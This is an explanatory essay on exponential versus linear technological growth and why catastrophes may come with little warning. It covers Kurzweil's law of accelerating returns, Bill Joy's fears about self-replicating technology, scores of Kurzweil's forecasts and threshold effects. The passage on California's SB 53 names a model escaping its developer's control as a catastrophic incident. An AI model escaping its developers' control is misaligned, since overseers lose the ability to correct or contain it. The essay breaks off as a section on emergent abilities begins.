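# Exponential and linear technological change, and why catastrophes may arrive with little warning

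## Linear growth, exponential growth and the argument in brief

A technology that improves linearly gains a fixed amount in each period, while one that improves exponentially multiplies by a fixed factor. The difference became a subject of public debate around 2000, largely because of the American inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil. He argued that technology improves exponentially, but that most people, including many experts, plan as if it improved linearly. If he is right, people will tend to expect large changes later than they happen. Some of those changes will be welcome, but others may be disasters, and a society that expects a disaster in a hundred years does little about it today.

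### Two kinds of growth

Take two quantities that both start at 1. One gains 1 every year, and the other doubles every year.

| Year | Gains 1 a year | Doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 |
| 6 | 7 | 64 |
| 7 | 8 | 128 |
| 8 | 9 | 256 |
| 9 | 10 | 512 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 |

The two quantities are equal at the start and after one year, so someone with only those two measurements could not tell which kind of growth was under way. After ten years the doubling quantity is 93 times as large as the other. A larger fixed gain delays the overtaking but does not prevent it. If the first quantity gained 1,000 a year instead of 1, the doubling quantity would still pass it in the fourteenth year.

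One formula covers every case of exponential growth:

x(t) = x0 · 2^(t/T)

Here x0 is the starting amount, t is the time since the start, and T is the doubling time, so t/T is the number of doublings so far. Calling growth exponential doesn't specify how fast it is, because that depends on T. In the table, x0 is 1 and T is one year, so the quantity reaches 2^10, or 1,024, after ten years. If T were two years, it would double only five times in that decade and reach 32.

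People more often quote growth as a percentage, which is easy to convert to a doubling time. A quantity growing continuously at a rate k per year follows x0 · e^(kt), where e is about 2.718. It doubles after T years, when e^(kT) = 2, so T = ln 2 / k. Since ln 2 is roughly 0.69, the doubling time in years is about 70 divided by the percentage growth rate, a rule of thumb the physicist Al Bartlett gives in *Forgotten Fundamentals of the Energy Crisis*. At 7% a year, a quantity doubles in about ten years. Growth of 1% a year is also exponential, but doubling takes about seventy years.

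This is the usual misunderstanding of the word. Oxford statisticians and doctors wrote CEBM's *Exponential growth* (2020) partly to correct it for newspaper readers during the Covid-19 pandemic. They explain that exponential growth has no single speed. The increase is proportional to the amount already there, so it is small while the amount is small and large once the amount is large.

The Oxford group's example is the count of confirmed Covid-19 cases in Britain when the country had no community testing and counted only hospital patients. The total rose from 11 on 23 February 2020 to 12,647 on 23 March, a little over ten doublings in 29 days. On an ordinary chart, the line stays near the bottom for the first two weeks and then climbs steeply. When the group plotted the logarithm of the same numbers, the line was nearly straight.

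The reason is in the formula. Taking logarithms to base 2 of both sides gives

log2 x(t) = log2 x0 + t/T

and the right-hand side is a starting value plus a fixed amount for each unit of time, which is linear growth. The epidemiologist Adam Kucharski, in *Exponentially counterintuitive*, puts it without the algebra: cases grow exponentially, but the *number of doublings* rises by the same amount every week. Replace the last column of the table with the number of doublings and it reads 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10.

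On a logarithmic scale, equal distances stand for equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 2 is as high as the step from 512 to 1,024. Exponential growth therefore appears as a straight line, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. With base-2 logarithms the slope is 1/T, where T is the doubling time. With natural logarithms it is the growth rate k, which the CEBM group measured at 0.251 a day for the British cases, giving a doubling time of 0.693 / 0.251, or 2.76 days. Linear growth rises at first on such a chart and then flattens, because each fixed gain is a smaller share of the total than the one before. A line that curves upward means that the doubling time is shrinking, and one that curves downward means that growth is slowing, as it must in any epidemic that runs short of people to infect.

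### Catastrophes, benefits and why timing matters to both

U.S. federal law sets a high threshold for a global catastrophe. The U.S. Code defines a global catastrophic risk as the risk of events serious enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", and an existential risk as the potential for human extinction. Its examples include pandemics, nuclear war, supervolcanoes, and intentional or accidental threats from the use and development of emerging technologies.

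California's 2025 law on developers of the most powerful AI models sets a far lower bar for catastrophe. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The law counts only certain kinds of incident, including expert-level help with a biological weapon and a model's escape from its developer's control.

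In the argument about exponential change, a catastrophic development is a new or newly cheap technological ability that makes harm on the federal scale a real possibility. Harm on the Californian scale also matters, both for its own sake and because an incident with sixty deaths may be the first clear sign that something much worse is near.

A large benefit, by contrast, is an improvement in human life on a comparable scale. Life expectancy was 37 years in 1800, and Kurzweil, in *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, credited technology with the gain since. He concluded that there is a moral duty to keep developing it. Often the benefit and the danger come from the same source. In the opening findings of the same AI law, California's legislators expect advances in medicine, wildfire prevention and climate science from the models whose dangers the law regulates.

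The timing of harms matters because protection takes time to build. Researchers need months or years to make a vaccine, and diplomats may need decades to agree on a treaty. Neither job gets quicker merely because the danger is doubling. The kind of growth people expect also determines how often they think they need to check on a danger. The U.S. Code requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to report to Congress within a year of the law's passage in December 2022, and every ten years after that. A danger that grows like the linear quantity in the table goes from 11 to 21 in its second decade, less than a doubling, so a report every ten years keeps up fairly well. But a danger that doubles every year grows 1,024-fold between reports. The Californian law requires the state's Department of Technology to reconsider every year which models and developers the law should cover.

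Timing matters for beneficial technologies too. People die of a disease in the years before its cure arrives, and if a cure comes sooner than anyone expected, there may be no factories ready to make it. Inventors face a similar problem. In *Kurzweil's Law*, a public talk, Kurzweil (2005) said that he began studying trends because an inventor has to design for the technology that will exist when the project is finished, not when it starts. Acting too early is also a mistake. A company can release a product before the parts it needs are cheap enough, and a government can spend heavily on protection against something that turns out to be fifty years away.

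### Bill Joy, the panellist and the hundred years

The exchange that gave Kurzweil his favourite illustration began in April 2000, when *Wired* published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" by Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems. Joy's main fear, according to The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000), was destructive self-replication, in which things made by genetic engineering, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) or robotics could make copies of themselves. He thought these technologies more dangerous than twentieth-century weapons of mass destruction because nobody would need a massive research facility to use them.

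That fear involves two kinds of exponential growth. One is the growth, over decades, of engineers' ability to build something that copies itself. Joy expected Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to last another 30 years, and the same line of progress to lead to molecular "assemblers". The other is the growth in the number of copies once a self-replicating thing is loose, which could take days, since each copy makes more. In the worst case, which nanotechnologists call grey goo, the copying would continue until it destroyed the biosphere. Joy also thought that assemblers might bring very cheap solar power and cures for cancer, but he still wanted people to give up certain lines of research, under a system of checks like the one for biological weapons.

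The Register's writer found the essay well worth reading but doubted that a robotic world was possible "in our lifetimes, if at all". One reason was the relative failure of artificial intelligence, an argument that now looks weak.

Kurzweil guessed that a conversation he had with Joy and the philosopher John Searle in a bar at Lake Tahoe had started Joy on his course. Afterwards Joy and Kurzweil often appeared together on panels, Joy as the pessimist and Kurzweil as the optimist. In *The 21st Century*, the text of a talk from November 2000, Kurzweil (2001) called Joy's remedy unworkable and "basically totalitarian". He said nanotechnology is the end result of thousands of separate projects that each make things a little smaller, so there is no one field to shut down. But he accepted that the dangers were real. In *Promise + Peril*, a reply to Joy, he warned that every college biotechnology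 laboratory might become able to create self-replicating pathogens, a less exotic danger than grey goo.

So on panels with other speakers Kurzweil, the optimist, often found himself defending the pessimist. At Harvard, a few weeks before the talk, a Nobel Prize-winning molecular scientist, whom Kurzweil does not name, said that self-replicating nanotechnology was a hundred years away and therefore nothing to worry about. Kurzweil answered that a hundred years was a fair estimate of the work involved at the current rate of progress. But by his reckoning that rate was doubling every decade, so the work would take only 20 or 25 years. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil 2001) gives the figure as 25 years and calls the panellist's assumption that progress will continue at the pace people are used to the "intuitive linear view".

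Kurzweil accepted the scientist's estimate that the job would take a hundred years of work at the pace of 2000. He disputed only how fast people would get through that work. His forecast of twenty-five years was apparently wrong too, since that period ended in late 2025 and nobody has publicly shown a self-replicating nanomachine of the sort Joy feared. Perhaps the job needed far more than a century's work, or the rate of progress did not double every ten years, or both. In any of these cases, the scientist's reasoning was still flawed because it assumed that the pace of one year would hold for the next hundred.

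The story comes from Kurzweil alone, so we don't know what the other person meant by a hundred years or whether he had allowed for acceleration. In an interview Kurzweil tells it more loosely, as an argument he has had with "people", which suggests that he had met the view more than once and perhaps that he had simplified the anecdote in retelling it.

### The argument in five steps

Without the anecdote, and without any particular date, the reasoning from exponential progress to sudden catastrophe goes like this:

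1. The capability of some technology grows exponentially, with a doubling time T.
2. The early doublings go unnoticed, because the amounts are still small.
3. People who do think about the future extend the present pace in a straight line, and so expect any danger to be a long way off.
4. Serious harm begins at a threshold, a fixed level of capability at which the technology starts to have a given large effect.
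5. So the warning time, from the first clear sign of the danger to the danger itself, is short.

The steps still follow from one another if "benefit" replaces "harm", so an optimist and a pessimist could both accept them. "Short" in the last step means a few doubling times, which may be days or decades. In the British epidemic, three doublings took about eight days. At 1% growth a year they would take about two centuries, which would usually be enough time to prepare.

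Each step of the argument can be tested separately. A capability that doubles at a steady rate forms a straight line when plotted over time on a logarithmic scale, and the plot also shows how long the trend lasts. Historians can study whether anyone noticed the early doublings, and the answer may differ between the public and the specialists who keep the charts. Psychologists can test how well people extrapolate growth by asking them to continue a series of growing numbers.

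The threshold is harder to test, since the worst harms have not happened. In an unfinished draft from 2018, Shovelain and Turchin modelled a world in which dangerous technology gets cheaper and more people acquire it every year. The accumulated chance of a global catastrophe in their model goes from negligible to overwhelming within a few doublings of capability, which is much like a threshold, though the equations contain no sharp cutoff. The numbers are assumed, and some of the formulas still carry the pair's queries to each other. They also found that smaller catastrophes could come before the largest ones and might halt the technology's growth altogether. If so, the fifth step is doubtful even where the first four are true, because the smaller catastrophe would itself be the warning.

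## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

The argument that exponential progress may lead to sudden catastrophe depends on some capability continuing to double. Many things double for a while and then stop, so a forecaster needs a reason to expect the doubling to continue. Kurzweil offered one in his 2001 essay, calling it the law of accelerating returns. He supported it with a small mathematical model and a century of data on the price of computing. He also used it to make dated forecasts, and many of those dates have now passed.

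### Why technology would speed up

Kurzweil treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution. He argues that in both, each stage supplies the tools for the next. DNA gave early life a way to record what worked, and later species built on that record. Engineers use current computers to design the next generation. Each round of work produces better tools, which shorten the next round, so growth is exponential.

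Spending creates another feedback loop. As computing gets cheaper and more useful, people spend more on it, which pays for further improvement and should raise the growth rate. Kurzweil calls this double exponential growth, in which the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially.

Kurzweil also had to answer the objection that any technical approach eventually runs out. He accepts that each approach, which he calls a paradigm, follows an S-curve, growing exponentially at first and then levelling off. But in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he said that a paradigm near its limit creates pressure to research the next one. When engineers could no longer make vacuum tubes smaller and cheaper in the 1950s, transistors took over. This pressure explains why people look for a replacement, but not why they would find one in time. His evidence that they do is that they have done so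 four times in computing.

In 2001 Kurzweil applied the law to "all of technology". By 2010 he had narrowed it to information technologies. When people asked why razors had gone from one blade to two to four but not to eight, he replied that shavers are "not (yet)" an information technology. He also said that medical progress was linear while it relied on accidental discoveries and became exponential once biologists could read the genome. The narrower law is easier to defend but harder to test, because a defender can always say that a technology that fails to grow exponentially hasn't become an information technology yet.

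### Five paradigms of computing

Kurzweil's best evidence is a chart of 49 calculators and computers that shows how many instructions per second $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation. The chart goes back to the electromechanical machines of the 1890 and 1900 U.S. censuses, and Kurzweil divides the period into five paradigms. Moore's law covers only the integrated circuit, which dates from about 1958.

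| Paradigm | Kurzweil's example |
|---|---|
| Electromechanical | Calculators used for the 1890 census |
| Relay | A British codebreaking machine of the Second World War |
| Vacuum tube | The CBS computer that predicted Eisenhower's election |
| Transistor | Machines used in the first space launches |
| Integrated circuit | The personal computer on which he dictated the essay |

The 49 machines formed an upward-bending curve on a logarithmic scale. According to Kurzweil, computing power per dollar doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by about 2000.

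Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to replace it, with carbon nanotubes as a leading candidate for building them. Manufacturers have since learned to stack memory chips, but they still make the chips from silicon.

### The model

The model has two main quantities. V is the power of computing, in calculations per second per unit of cost, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a speed proportional to V:

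V = c1 · W

dW/dt = c2 · V

Put the first equation into the second and write k for c1 · c2. Then dW/dt = kW, and the solution is

W = W0 · e^(kt)

which is ordinary exponential growth with a doubling time of 0.69/k. (The 2001 essay writes W as a running total that starts from nothing. Read literally, that would leave W at zero for ever, so the model has to begin with some knowledge, W0.)

Now add spending. Let N, the money people spend on computation, grow as e^(rt), and let knowledge accumulate in proportion to N times V. With the initial level of spending absorbed into k, this gives

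dW/dt = k · e^(rt) · W

Kurzweil's printed answer in 2001 was

V = Ca · (Cb^(Cc·t))^(Cd·t)

and he called it a double exponential. It isn't one. Raising a power to a power multiplies the exponents, so the formula is the same as Ca · Cb^(Cc·Cd·t²), which grows only as exp(t²). Its growth rate rises by a fixed amount each year, so the rate itself grows linearly.

The correct solution takes two more steps. Dividing the equation by W shows that knowledge grows at the rate k · e^(rt), which rises exponentially along with spending. Adding up that rate from time 0 to time t gives the logarithm of W, and so

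W = W0 · exp((k/r) · (e^(rt) − 1))

This is a true double exponential. Since V is proportional to W, computing power follows the same curve.

If both formulas give ten doublings of V in the first decade and spending doubles every decade, the printed formula gives a total of 40 doublings after two decades, 160 after four and 360 after six. The correct solution gives fewer at first, 30 after two decades and 150 after four, but 630 after six.

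Kurzweil corrected this slip in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his next book. There he wrote the model as a differential equation and reached the double exponential, apart from a constant that only changes the meaning of W0. The slip therefore doesn't affect his conclusion, but the assumptions are a bigger problem. He calls it conservative to make V merely proportional to W, because independent inventions tend to multiply each other's effects. But the appendix also shows that if knowledge grew at a rate proportional to any power of itself above 1, it would become infinite at a finite date. He rejects that result because matter and energy are apparently finite, so he needs the "conservative" assumption to be almost exactly right.

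Applying the model to the early twentieth century is also odd, because computers could hardly have helped much in designing census tabulators.

### What $1,000 bought in 2023

For forecasting, Kurzweil fitted a curve to the data. In slightly simpler notation than his, it says that the calculations per second that $1,000 will buy are

10^(6 · 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

Kurzweil's formula for the computing power that $1,000 buys gives a hundred-thousandth of a calculation per second in 1900, about 2.5 billion in 2000 and 1.1 × 10^16 in 2023. The 2023 figure mattered to him because it was roughly his estimate of the human brain's capacity. In 2001 he put that capacity at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, assuming 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second in each connection. In 2005 he used 10^16. Both versions predicted that $1,000 would buy a brain's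 worth of computing in around 2023.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, has since estimated the computing performance buyers got per dollar by dividing the total performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by the money spent on them. In early 2023 a dollar bought 5.6 × 10^11 bit-operations per second, a unit that multiplies the number of operations by the number of bits each one handles. For the 8-bit arithmetic common in AI, this is about 7 × 10^13 operations per second for $1,000, or roughly 1/150 of Kurzweil's figure. By the end of 2025 performance per dollar had risen to two and a half times its early 2023 level, but Kurzweil's formula gave about 10^17, roughly 600 times Epoch's estimate.

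Part of the gap comes from how the comparison is made. Kurzweil's dollars are worth nearly twice as much as today's, and Epoch AI averages over all purchases, including expensive ones. Google's best chip in the data is about two and a half times as cost-effective as the late-2025 average. But the figures also overstate the chips' cost-effectiveness, because they use peak speeds and leave out the cost of the rest of the server. From 2000 onward, Kurzweil counted the simpler calculations that neural networks need, which he thought would be at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary ones. This doesn't narrow the gap, because AI chips are built for those calculations and the measured prices already include the saving.

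The forecast was therefore about 100 times too high. If prices keep improving at the pace Epoch AI found, $1,000 will buy 10^16 operations per second around 2036. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, the main text of Kurzweil's 2005 book also gave a slower schedule, in which $1,000 would buy 10^17 operations per second in the early 2030s, although the formula in the appendix reaches that level by the end of 2025. On Epoch AI's trend, $1,000 would buy that much in the early 2040s.

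The prediction missed because the doubling time stopped shrinking. In Kurzweil's formula, it falls from about four years in 1900 to 1.2 years in 2000 and 0.9 years in 2023. The measured doubling times are all longer.

| Estimate | Doubling time of computing per dollar |
|---|---|
| Kurzweil's formula, at 2023 | 0.9 years |
| Kurzweil, in *The Singularity is Nearer* | 1.3 years |
| Epoch AI, AI chips sold in 2023–2025 | 1.7 years |
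| Rahman (2024), in *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year* | 2.6 years |

An older Epoch AI comparison of published estimates listed doubling times for value for money of 2.32 years for ordinary processors over the long run and 4.4 years for another series. Its newest estimate has a 90% range of 1.4 to 2.3 years. Growth was also uneven, with value for money rising only 6% a year until mid-2024 and then roughly doubling in a year as buyers moved to a new generation of Nvidia chips.

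Kurzweil's own later figures also show much less acceleration than his formula implied. In his 2024 book, he reports that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005, whereas his formula had implied about 220,000 times. The book's chart of price and performance since 1939 shows "a roughly straight line" on a logarithmic scale, perhaps with a slight bend. A straight line on that scale means simple exponential growth. He also says that a dollar buys 1.6 trillion times as much computing as it did in 1959. Together, the two figures imply a doubling every 20 months up to 2005 and every 16 months afterwards, but this speedup is based on only a few machines.

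The double exponential fitted the twentieth century but failed as a forecast for the twenty-first. Its weak point is probably the assumption that the growth rate of V (computing power per dollar) is proportional to N (spending on computing). Epoch AI's figures show spending on AI chips rising about sixteenfold after inflation, from about $4 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025. AI chips are only part of all computing, so N rose by less. Even so, if more spending shortened the doubling time in proportion, chips' performance per dollar would have been doubling every few months by 2025, whereas it took about a year to double even in the fastest period.

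Simple exponential growth is enough for the argument about sudden change. A capability that doubles every year and a half grows about a hundredfold in ten years.

### Twenty thousand years of progress

In the most quoted claim of his 2001 essay, Kurzweil says that the overall rate of technological progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will see about 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate.

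The arithmetic is easy to check. If the rate starts at one year of progress per year and doubles every ten years, then after t years it is 2^(t/10). Adding that up over t years gives

(10 / ln 2) · (2^(t/10) − 1)

and for a century this is 14.43 × 1,023, or about 14,800 years. Kurzweil's larger number seems to come from crediting each decade with the rate it reaches at its end: 20 years of progress in the first decade, 40 in the second, 80 in the third and so on. Those sum to 20,460. Crediting each decade with its opening rate would give 10,230.

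The same shortcut explains his answer to the Nobel Prize-winning panellist. He credits the first decade with 20 years of progress and the second with 40. The remaining 40 take five years at the third decade's rate of eight years of progress per calendar year, for a total of 25 years. With smooth growth, a hundred years of progress takes 29.9 years, so on his own premises the century of work the panellist had in mind would last until about 2030, not 2025.

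The difficulty of defining a year of progress is a much bigger problem than an error of a third. If progress means doublings of computing per dollar, the best-measured case, the growth rate in Kurzweil's fitted formula doubles only about every 57 years. The twenty-first century would then contain 196 years of progress at the rate of 2000, and the first hundred of those would take 65 years. If progress means the raw number of calculations, the total is astronomically larger than 20,000. Kurzweil's doubling every decade refers instead to what he calls the paradigm-shift rate, the speed at which new basic approaches replace old ones, for which he has no unit.

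In *Kurzweilomics*, the economist Kling (2005) reasoned that technological innovation drives labour productivity, so if the rate of innovation doubles each decade, productivity growth should too. American productivity had been growing at about 3.5% a year. That rate would rise to 7% in the decade to 2015 and 14% in the decade to 2025, making output per worker more than seven times as high by 2025. Kling hoped this would happen and noted that the recent acceleration was consistent with it, but growth stayed in the low single digits in both decades.

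Kurzweil could answer, perhaps correctly, that the translation is Kling's and that official statistics miss much of the value of new technology. But he had called the law "fundamentally an economic theory", and statisticians would have to miss nearly all of the gain to measure 14% a year as 2%.

### Choosing the milestones

Kurzweil's evidence for an accelerating paradigm-shift rate is a set of charts in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). For each milestone in the history of life and technology, he plots how long ago it happened against how long the next one took to arrive. On logarithmic axes, the points lie close to a straight line. The intervals shrink from two billion years, between the origin of life and the first complex cells, to fourteen years, between the personal computer and the World Wide Web.

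An obvious objection is that Kurzweil might have unintentionally chosen milestones that fit the line. *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’* similarly argues that he seems to have cherry-picked his charts of particular technologies, leaving out the many that did not follow his law.

Kurzweil answered the objection about milestones by plotting fifteen lists compiled by other people, including ones from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and Carl Sagan's "cosmic calendar". Together they formed a thicker line with the same slope. The physicist Theodore Modis then grouped the events into 28 clusters to remove disagreements over dates, and the trend remained.

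This shows that Kurzweil didn't rig his own list, but it doesn't remove a bias that all the list-makers share. People know the recent past in more detail than the distant past, so anyone's list will be crowded near the present. Suppose someone names one great event from 1,000 years ago, one from 100 years ago and one from 10 years ago. The gaps between them are 900 and 90 years, so they appear to be shrinking towards zero at the present. A historian who picked events the same way in 1900 would have found the gaps shrinking towards zero in 1900.

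The shape of the line is also a problem. On these charts, a straight line of this slope means that each gap is a fixed fraction of the time left before the present, so the rate of change doubles whenever the distance to the present halves. The next doubling would take 500 years for someone living 1,000 years before the chart's end date, and ten years for someone living 20 years before it. This is hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling is quicker than the last and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. Exponential growth, such as a rate that doubles every decade, would give a sharply curved line on the same chart. So even if the milestones are sound, they don't support the claim of exponential growth, only the weaker claim, which few people would dispute, that large changes come much faster now than they did 10,000 years ago.

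### The dated predictions

Unlike most futurists, Kurzweil has written down many specific, dated predictions. *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, published in 1999, contains predictions for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099, and the first two of those dates have passed.

In 2010 Kurzweil himself scored the book's 147 predictions for 2009. He rated 115 entirely correct, 17 partially correct, 3 wrong and 12 "essentially correct", by which he meant that they would come true within a few years. An earlier count of 108 predictions found 102 correct or essentially correct, but IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* described scoring them as "a difficult and contentious exercise".

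Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked volunteers to judge Kurzweil's predictions. He split the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements, and nine volunteers rated them on a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle (Armstrong 2013, *Assessing Kurzweil*). A second group, recruited through a separate website, judged them more harshly. In 2020 he repeated the exercise for the 2019 predictions, with 34 volunteers and 105 statements. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the results.

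| Scorer | Predictions for | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 86% | 2% (and 12% partially correct) |
| Armstrong, first group | 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Armstrong, second group | 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's volunteers, as reported by Slashdot | 2019 | 24% | 67% |

The gap between 86% and 42% comes largely from differences in how people read the predictions. Kurzweil had predicted that personal computers would be commonly embedded in clothing and jewellery. In 2010 he marked this true because people carried iPods in their pockets and wore the smaller ones as pins. He had also predicted displays that project images directly onto the eye, and he counted this as correct because some military units had them and he had never said they would be common. Most readers in 1999 would probably have expected more from both predictions.

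Armstrong's scores lack a baseline, because nobody knows how well another informed person would have done in 1999. Some statements were also much easier to get right than others. For example, Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true, so Kurzweil got credit for saying that something would not change.

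Armstrong concluded that even 30% was far better than chance for predictions this specific, and that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but a very poor judge of his own accuracy. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, reached much the same view. The worse result for 2019 is a problem for the law, because a forecaster with the right growth curve should not lose so much accuracy when he looks ten years further ahead.

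Many of Kurzweil's worst predictions for 2019 involved virtual reality, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images so good that a caller might seem to be in the room. One reader of Armstrong's results observed that Kurzweil tended to overestimate changes in hardware and biology and did much better on software. He predicted real-time captions and machine translation in ordinary conversation for 2019, and both had arrived only a few years earlier.

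His best-known forecasts are about AI, and they have held up well. In the 1980s he predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and one did in 1997. In 1999 he predicted that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that its typed conversation would be indistinguishable from a human's. A 2018 survey of AI experts put human-level machine intelligence at around 2060. Kurzweil notes that the consensus on the forecasting site Metaculus had moved to 2029 by May 2022, and it later went as early as 2026.

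Cheap hardware cannot be the whole reason Kurzweil's AI predictions did well, since $1,000 buys about a hundredth of the computing he expected. Companies made up much of the difference by spending more. On Epoch AI's figures, the total performance of AI chips sold per quarter rose about fortyfold from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, and better performance per dollar accounts for a factor of only two and a half.

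## Why steady doubling looks flat and then sudden

Exponential growth with a constant doubling time can produce enormous changes within decades, but that alone doesn't explain why they seem sudden. An exponential curve has no corner, though the choice of axes can make it appear to have one. People often explain the suddenness by this apparent corner, where a curve that has run along the bottom of the chart seems to turn upward. Kurzweil (2020), in *celebrating*, a selection of his essays for the fifteenth anniversary of *The Singularity Is Near*, likewise divides exponential growth into a slow "early phase" and a "late, explosive phase".

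### No bend in the curve

Take the formula x(t) = x0 · 2^(t/T), where T is the doubling time, and start the chart s years later. The new curve is

x(t + s) = 2^(s/T) · x(t)

so every value has grown by the same factor, 2^(s/T). Shrink the vertical axis by that factor and the original curve comes back exactly. If a technology doubles every year, a chart of the 1980s drawn in 1990 and a chart of the 1990s drawn in 2000 look identical. In both, the line stays in the bottom tenth for nearly seven years and then climbs steeply, so readers in 1990 and readers in 2000 would each think that the turning point had come about three years before.

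The position of the apparent corner depends on the chart's axes. Suppose a square chart covers W years and its height H is the quantity's value on the last day. A quantity x with doubling time T grows at a rate of kx a year, where k = 0.69/T, so on paper the line reaches 45 degrees when kx · W/H = 1, or x = H/(kW). If the chart covers ten doublings, kW is 6.9 and the corner comes at 14% of the final height, 2.8 doublings before the end. If it covers twenty, the corner comes 3.8 doublings before the end. Adding another year of data also moves the corner.

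In 2001, Kurzweil described the Singularity, his name for a future burst of very rapid change, as the "nearly vertical phase" of exponential growth. He added that growth rates would stay finite, with no mathematical discontinuity, and that the change would seem like a break only to people with our present limited understanding. That is partly right, but some changes are sudden even for people who understand exponentials well, for reasons unrelated to the shape of the curve.

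### Thresholds

In a familiar riddle, a weed doubles its area every day and covers a pond on day 30. It covers half the pond on day 29, a quarter on day 28, 3% on day 25 and 0.1% on day 20. Someone who walks past on day 20, two-thirds of the way through, sees an almost clear pond. The weed doubles daily throughout, but the last week looks dramatic because the pond has a fixed size and people judge the weed by how much of the pond it covers.

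A quantity at 1% of any threshold is log2(100), or about 6.6, doublings away from it, whatever the doubling time. The weed covers that distance in less than a week, while a technology that doubles every 20 months takes 11 years.

A forecaster doesn't need to know the threshold very accurately either. Kurzweil tells the story of the inventor of chess, who asked the emperor of China for one grain of rice on the first square of the board, two on the second, four on the third and so on. After 32 squares the inventor has about 4 billion grains, which Kurzweil calls one large field's worth. After 64 he would have 18 million trillion, which would require rice fields covering twice the surface of the Earth. If the emperor's granary holds a trillion grains, he runs out on square 40. If it holds a thousand times as much, he runs out on square 50. A thousandfold mistake about the size of the granary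 therefore changes the answer by only ten squares, though ten doublings may still take many years.

How soon doubling gets the emperor into trouble depends on how rich he is, so the halfway line of the chessboard has no special significance. Kurzweil placed the start of the trouble there, and remarked in 2001 that computers had just passed it, after slightly more than 32 doublings since the Second World War.

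His example from recent history is the internet. In the 1980s it grew from 20,000 to 80,000 connected machines in two years, and the general public didn't notice. A decade later it grew from 20 million to 80 million, also in two years, and everyone noticed. Both were fourfold increases, but the first added 60,000 machines and the second added 60 million. Hardly anyone in the 1980s had met an internet user, but by the late 1990s many people had.

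Kurzweil plotted the number of internet hosts twice, once on an ordinary scale and once on a logarithmic one. The first chart looks almost flat until the mid-1990s. The second shows steady growth throughout, which he took as evidence that the internet's arrival was "perfectly predictable". The number of machines was predictable, as long as the trend held. But Kurzweil notes in the same essay that the World Wide Web hadn't existed a decade earlier, and nobody could have learned from a count of machines in 1985 that people would use them to shop or read the news. A forecaster could have predicted roughly when there would be 80 million hosts without knowing why that number would matter.

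In Kurzweil's other case, everyone knew the threshold. The Human Genome Project set out in 1990 to read the three billion letters of human DNA in fifteen years. According to Kurzweil, critics pointed out that this would take thousands of years at the speed of the time, yet the project finished slightly ahead of schedule. He was writing in early 2001, when the scientists had a draft, and they announced the finished version in 2003. He doesn't name the critics or give the yearly output, but the arithmetic is plausible. A job that would take 3,000 years at the first year's speed takes only fifteen if output grows by 66% a year. At that rate, the scientists would have read less than 2% of the genome after seven years and about 8% after ten, so they would have seemed far behind schedule for most of the project.

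A private company, Celera, joined the race to sequence the human genome in 1998, and the public project sped up in response. Some of the rapid progress near the end therefore came from competition and money rather than from a steady trend in technology.

When growth seems sudden only because it crosses a threshold, anyone who measures it from the beginning can see the doublings, whether in the weed, the machines or the letters of DNA. The Oxford group could see them in the British Covid-19 cases.

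### All-or-nothing outcomes

Some tasks fail if any one step goes wrong. If such a task has ten steps, and each succeeds independently with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability p^10. That is about 3% when p is 70% and about 60% when p is 95%.

Now let the workers improve steadily, so that the chance of an error on each step halves every year.

| Year | Chance of error on each step | Chance of getting all ten right |
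|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 0.00001% |
| 1 | 40% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 20% | 11% |
| 3 | 10% | 35% |
| 4 | 5% | 60% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 78% |
| 6 | 1.25% | 88% |

On a logarithmic scale, the error rate falls in a straight line. But someone who records only finished tasks sees almost none at first, and then sees the success rate rise from 0.6% to 60% in three years. The rise comes later for longer tasks. A task of L steps has a 50% chance of success when the error rate per step is about 0.69/L, which is 7% for ten steps and 0.7% for a hundred. At this pace of improvement, the hundred-step task reaches that point a little over three years after the ten-step one.

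A worker who notices and fixes mistakes will do better than the formula p^10 predicts, so success on real tasks may rise sharply earlier than the table suggests.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers argued over this effect in language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of one). By 2022 they knew that a model's average error in predicting text, called its loss, falls smoothly as developers give it more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and more computation. Performance on particular tasks did not seem to improve as smoothly.

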